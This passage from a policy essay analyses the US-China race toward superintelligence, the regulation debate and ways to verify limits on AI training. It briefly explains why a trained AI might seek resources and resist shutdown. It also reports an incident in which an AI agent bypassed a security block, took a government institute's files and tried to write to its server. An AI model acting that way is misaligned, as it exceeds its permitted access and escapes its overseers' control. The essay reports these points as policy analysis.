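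The model takes each team's capability as given, so it cannot show whether trying to build a lead makes the follower invest more, which is the main thing the two sides dispute. It also assumes that only the first AI matters. If a second developer could still do well, as the slow spread of earlier technologies suggests, teams would have less reason to cut corners.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war because of the fear, described earlier, of a shift in power. Or people might lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

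Loss of control is the least familiar of these risks. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so the model might act on a goal they didn't intend once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system may try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues think racing increases the risk of losing control because it leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes joint work with China harder. They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

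Critics find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, that the United States could then frighten China into accepting American safety rules or remove its government with tolerable losses, and that American leaders would make safety a priority. It also overlooks the risk that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

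They advise Washington to do more safety research, share the results and bring Chinese experts into existing forums. No country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

This advice has two serious problems. First, some alignment methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up in a way that sharing warhead locks did not. The second problem is what Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for all. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance of acting recklessly, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with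 five. This supports having fewer capable developers, and therefore export controls, but it does not establish which country's developers should be restricted.

Bauschard raises a related problem for Amodei. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. An accident in the leading country would be dangerous because of the same capabilities that make its lead valuable.

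### The China argument in American debates over regulation

In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI while arguing against safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Six weeks later, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns of the risks officials might accept in a race.

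*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China has been used in policy debates. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still making the argument in September 2026, when he said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not.

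Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks all three of its promises are false.

The sacrifice is supposed to bring a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages can understate the gap, as discussed earlier. Measured in months, the gap has neither vanished nor grown steadily since 2023. It is more durable than Abiri suggests, but it leaves Amodei only a small margin to use.

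Supporters of deregulation also say it speeds up innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and compares them with the environmental standards that helped Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes proposals that would make companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities, and finds that they would cost very little compared with training. If such rules took 2 per cent of a developer's compute, and compute grew fourfold a year, the delay would be about five days, far shorter than a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against disclosure and testing rules, but a stronger one against rules that limit the speed of development.

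The last promised benefit of racing is greater national security, but Abiri expects racing to weaken it, first through easily produced disinformation, then through easier access to biological weapons, and finally through AI that nobody controls. The best reply is that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and anyone can download a Chinese model and remove its refusals. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants would still work. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous one whichever model the customer used.

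Supporters of regulation also cite competition with China. Amodei presents evaluators, limits on the speed of AI development and export controls as one programme. China itself has security assessments for public chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any such rule means losing to China. Nvidia cites the same competition as a reason to sell China more chips. Since fear of China is used to argue for both regulation and deregulation, and for both tighter and looser trade rules, it cannot show which of these policies is right.

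### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In the model, a follower that cares little about winning puts little pressure on the leader. If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, the United States has more room for caution than Bessent acknowledges.

The Party's plans focus mostly on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan aims for 90 per cent use of new smart devices and agents by 2030, and sets no date for superintelligence. According to a JPMorganChase report, the US government concentrates on frontier AI, while China's puts more weight on spreading cheap, "good enough" models through its economy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, called for self-reliance in chips and software, useful applications, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

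Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of AGI, though the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Company leaders have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng has said that AGI is DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as a step towards superintelligence. Such statements help to attract staff and investors, as they do in California, but DeepSeek's work on the hardest reasoning problems suggests that its aim is sincere.

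Chinese spending on AI looks modest by American standards. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years, while Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in that year alone. China's national AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). These sums do not look like a crash programme for superintelligence, but Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want, so low spending is weaker evidence of low ambition than it would be if they could.

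Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American worries in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI turning into worries about China in particular. Rendall and colleagues add that groups with privileged information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officials warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built a large force of its own.

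Anthropic disagrees. Chhabra (2025), who leads its national security policy, testified to the Senate in December 2025 that the Party seeks dominance in AI and that advanced chips are the most important thing the United States can control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the 2017 plan's goal of leading the world by 2030 gives some support to the claim about the Party's aims.

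Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim concerns only a race to superintelligence for the sake of dominance, and is compatible with fierce competition over models, chips and customers. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* describes China as running several races at once, including one to keep pace with American models. That seems the best reading of the public record. Chinese companies want AGI, the Party wants to spread AI throughout the economy and stop depending on American suppliers, and there is no public sign of a state project to reach superintelligence first.

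Rendall and colleagues count the lack of secrecy and technology controls as a sign that no full race is under way, but this could change quickly. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export licences for its largest models, and it had already told some researchers to avoid the United States. Both steps could be responses to American controls, as happens in a security dilemma.

### Safety work at Chinese developers

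Whether an American lead protects anyone also depends on how careful Chinese developers are. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and to be open about safety. Zhipu had made similar commitments alongside American and European companies at a summit in Seoul that May. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as copying themselves without permission and helping with biological weapons.

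The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek got D and Alibaba got D−, but two American companies, xAI and Meta, also got D. The graders relied heavily on what companies publish, which may count against developers that report to regulators in private. CAISI's tests of misuse, described earlier, did not depend on publications and also found weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models.

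Chinese regulation has focused on political content, but its scope is growing. A September 2025 national framework lists loss of human control over AI among the risks to manage. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Such an agency may take "security" to mean protecting the Party as much as preventing accidents.

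Chinese developers' weak safety practice is a reason to keep them well behind, but also a reason not to make them hurry. A developer that is short of chips and afraid of falling further behind is likely to cut safety work before it cuts the work that improves its models.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

China's foreign ministry answered the September essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and called on everyone to work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

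Stan reports a sharper reply from China's commerce ministry, which accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry did use those words, but on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), was a response to an American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The statement is also relevant to Amodei's plan, because his essay asks for a crackdown on distillation. The ministry also said there that it was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States.

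In interviews for Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security raises an AI company's valuation. Telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang thought Amodei's plan was contradictory because he acknowledges that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation but also tries to hold China back. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and chose whom to interview, but American critics have also raised the objection about commercial motives.

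Rivals can restrict each other and still make agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear missiles in 1972. But those talks began after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, whereas Amodei is asking China to accept limits while the United States widens its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. If Salib is right, the part of Amodei's plan that gives American developers more time makes the plan's third step, an agreement with China, harder to reach.

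## What the United States and China can agree on

The United States and China could reduce some of these dangers without either country winning, because neither would gain from an accidental war or from AI that nobody controlled. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit the AI they build. To enforce a limit, each would have to check how the other was using its chips, and the methods for that are only partly ready.

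How much trust an agreement needs depends on what a government would lose if the other one cheated.

| Agreement | Cost if the other side cheats | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Giving away more than one learns | Officials met in May 2024 and September 2026 |
| Reporting AI incidents | A late or false warning | Channel agreed in September 2026, with no public definition of an incident |
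| Human control of nuclear use | A higher risk of accidental war, which the cheat shares | Shared position since November 2024 |
| Limits on training | Possibly a lasting disadvantage | No agreement |

### Exchanging information

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session had no significant results, but says both sides identified risks that needed more work. President Trump agreed to a new round when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), counts a discussion during trade talks that September as the first dialogue.

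Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" that would hold its next exchange "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the White House version lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" due to meet "by November 2026". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. In Xinhua's account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, only Trump uses that term.

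It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October China's foreign ministry would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions a session of the dialogue or any result from it.

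Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value AI talks with China because they give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to say little.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 2 October, a week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety and had instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies. According to Xinhua, Trump had told Xi during the White House talks that the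 two countries should cooperate more on AI.

### Reporting incidents

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would have to report. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said in a programme by China's state broadcaster CCTV that he understood the channel was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

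CCTV also describes an incident that suggests how the channel might be used. In June an OpenAI agent that was gathering Australian health data got around a security block, took internal files from a government health institute and tried to write to its server. OpenAI apologised in September. If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage.

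A prompt explanation from Washington might have calmed them, but only if they believed it, since a government could pass off deliberate spying as an accident. Sending the agent's logs would make the explanation more credible but might reveal company or government secrets.

Crisis communication also depends on someone answering the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. According to Xinhua's list of September results, the two armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

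### Keeping people in control of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese wording reported by CCTV matches, and both governments added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing separated itself from Moscow by agreeing.

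Neither government can inspect the software in the other's command system to verify the promise that a person will make the final decision to launch weapons. But the promise needs little checking, because a government that let AI launch its weapons would endanger itself too. The promise is also narrow, since AI may still detect an apparent attack and recommend a response.

Bessent claimed a broader result from Shenzhen. He said in one sentence that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that humans should be involved in any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second.

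Xinhua reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and always keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders set out contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The Lima sentence remains the firmer commitment until Beijing confirms that understanding.

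### How to check a limit on training

A limit on training would probably cap the number of operations a developer may use, for example at 10^26, the threshold in China's draft export list and in American rules that the Trump administration has dropped. Sullivan notes that counting missiles is far easier than counting algorithms or working out what an algorithm can do. Most proposals would therefore verify a limit by checking chips. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The team concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these approaches, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested.

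#### Counting chips

Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory. This would catch a large new supply, but not chips that buyers already own, and the owners of smuggled chips would have particular reason to hide them. Epoch AI's figures put China's stock at about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If China declared its stock and inspectors confirmed 99 per cent of it, the remaining 20,000 could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days at full speed, or in about five months at the 40 per cent of full speed common in large training runs.

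#### Watching data centres

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, and its cooling equipment and electrical substations are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI has tracked the largest American data centres this way since 2025. But the 20,000 hidden chips would need only about 28 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use, and their owner could spread them over several sites.

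Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing either. Devices on the network cables could help distinguish training from serving users, because chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that serve separate users. This test is getting less reliable because in much of the newest training, the model attempts thousands of tasks and learns from its scores, and most of that work looks like serving users in the network traffic.

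#### Mechanisms on the chip

A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. It would detect a chip that someone had moved, but would not identify a Chinese customer in Shenzhen who was renting a chip in another country.

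More ambitious designs would make a chip record its work, or stop after a set number of operations unless both governments renewed its licence. Older chips lack such features, and a state that physically holds a chip might be able to extract its secret key. Beijing also has reason to fear that Washington would use these features to spy or to switch chips off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors.

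#### Inspectors

Inspectors could check a developer's account of its work by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a version of this in 2023. The developer saves copies of its model during training. An inspector takes one copy and the data that came next, reruns that stretch, and should get almost exactly the next saved copy. If a share f of a data centre's work is undeclared, and inspectors check n stretches at random, the chance of finding at least one undeclared stretch is

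1 − (1 − f)^n

With 60 checks, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that hides 5 per cent of its work, but only a 45 per cent chance if it hides 1 per cent. They can't catch anything at a site they don't know about. They would also handle a company's most valuable secrets, so they would have to rerun the work on a sealed machine that both governments had examined.

Together these methods could probably expose a secret project with hundreds of thousands of chips. A project with a few thousand would be much harder to find, which matters more as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

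### Whether export controls should come first

Anthropic proposes that the United States bargain from strength. The argument is that a country expecting to catch up within months has little to gain from a freeze, while one that is falling behind might accept a limit that also binds the leader. Bessent likewise calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Critics expect the controls to make an agreement harder. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should develop their own strengths "rather than guard against each other". The controls also affect how inspectors would check compliance. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips. If Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips, a mechanism designed by Nvidia will not cover those chips, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

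The point about shared hardware is weaker than the one about hidden chips. After the H20 dispute, Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American chip to report on a Chinese developer, but a separate monitoring device designed by engineers from both countries could work with either country's chips. Building one would be difficult. Hatz reviews research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

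So far, US chip controls have not prevented agreements that need little trust. The Lima statement came two years after the first controls and 16 days before another round. Washington announced its rule on rented chips in the same week as the Shenzhen talks. Neither case shows whether Beijing would admit inspectors while Washington was trying to deprive Chinese developers of chips.

A third possibility is to make access to chips part of an agreement. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, also in Hatz's review, would have member states regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold key inputs from countries that stayed out. China would need to be able to join on acceptable terms. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups.

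### Arms control with the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles only once they were close to parity. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had about twice as many strategic warheads, so each side had an advantage. The agreement limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. Hatz cites a similar finding that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This history is evidence against waiting to negotiate until China is far behind.

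The United States and the Soviet Union made modest agreements earlier, when the United States was well ahead. In 1963 it had more than six times as many nuclear warheads, yet that year the two countries set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Parity therefore seems less important for promises that demand little or are easy to check, and China and the United States are now roughly at the stage of making such promises.

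The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles is a better example for supporters of pressure. In 1983 the United States began placing new missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, Moscow agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington did, and let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. How much of this was due to the American missiles and how much to Gorbachev is still disputed. But the missiles were useful in bargaining because Washington was willing to give them up. According to Stanciuc, chip controls were not part of the September talks in Manhattan, so Washington could not use them that way there.

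The Cold War also weakens the claim that export controls destroy the trust needed for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Western countries restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviets. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Soviet missiles did not depend on American parts, and checking them did not require knowing who owned which computer.

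Parity may also work differently in AI. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, so a few hundred more warheads changed little. A small lead in AI could matter a great deal if AI speeds up its own development. In the race model described earlier, close rivals also cut the most precautions. Parity might therefore make an agreement easier to reach but the period before it more dangerous.

Sullivan lists other differences. The same AI model can be used for science and war, and by terrorists as well as states. In the United States, competing private companies build AI, and experts disagree about how capable it will become. AI also changes faster than missiles did. The talks that led to the 1972 agreement took two and a half years. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a developer at the end of talks that long could do with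 10^26 operations what would have taken about 1.6 × 10^27 at the start. A treaty limiting training compute would need to lower the limit on a schedule or give a joint body the power to lower it.
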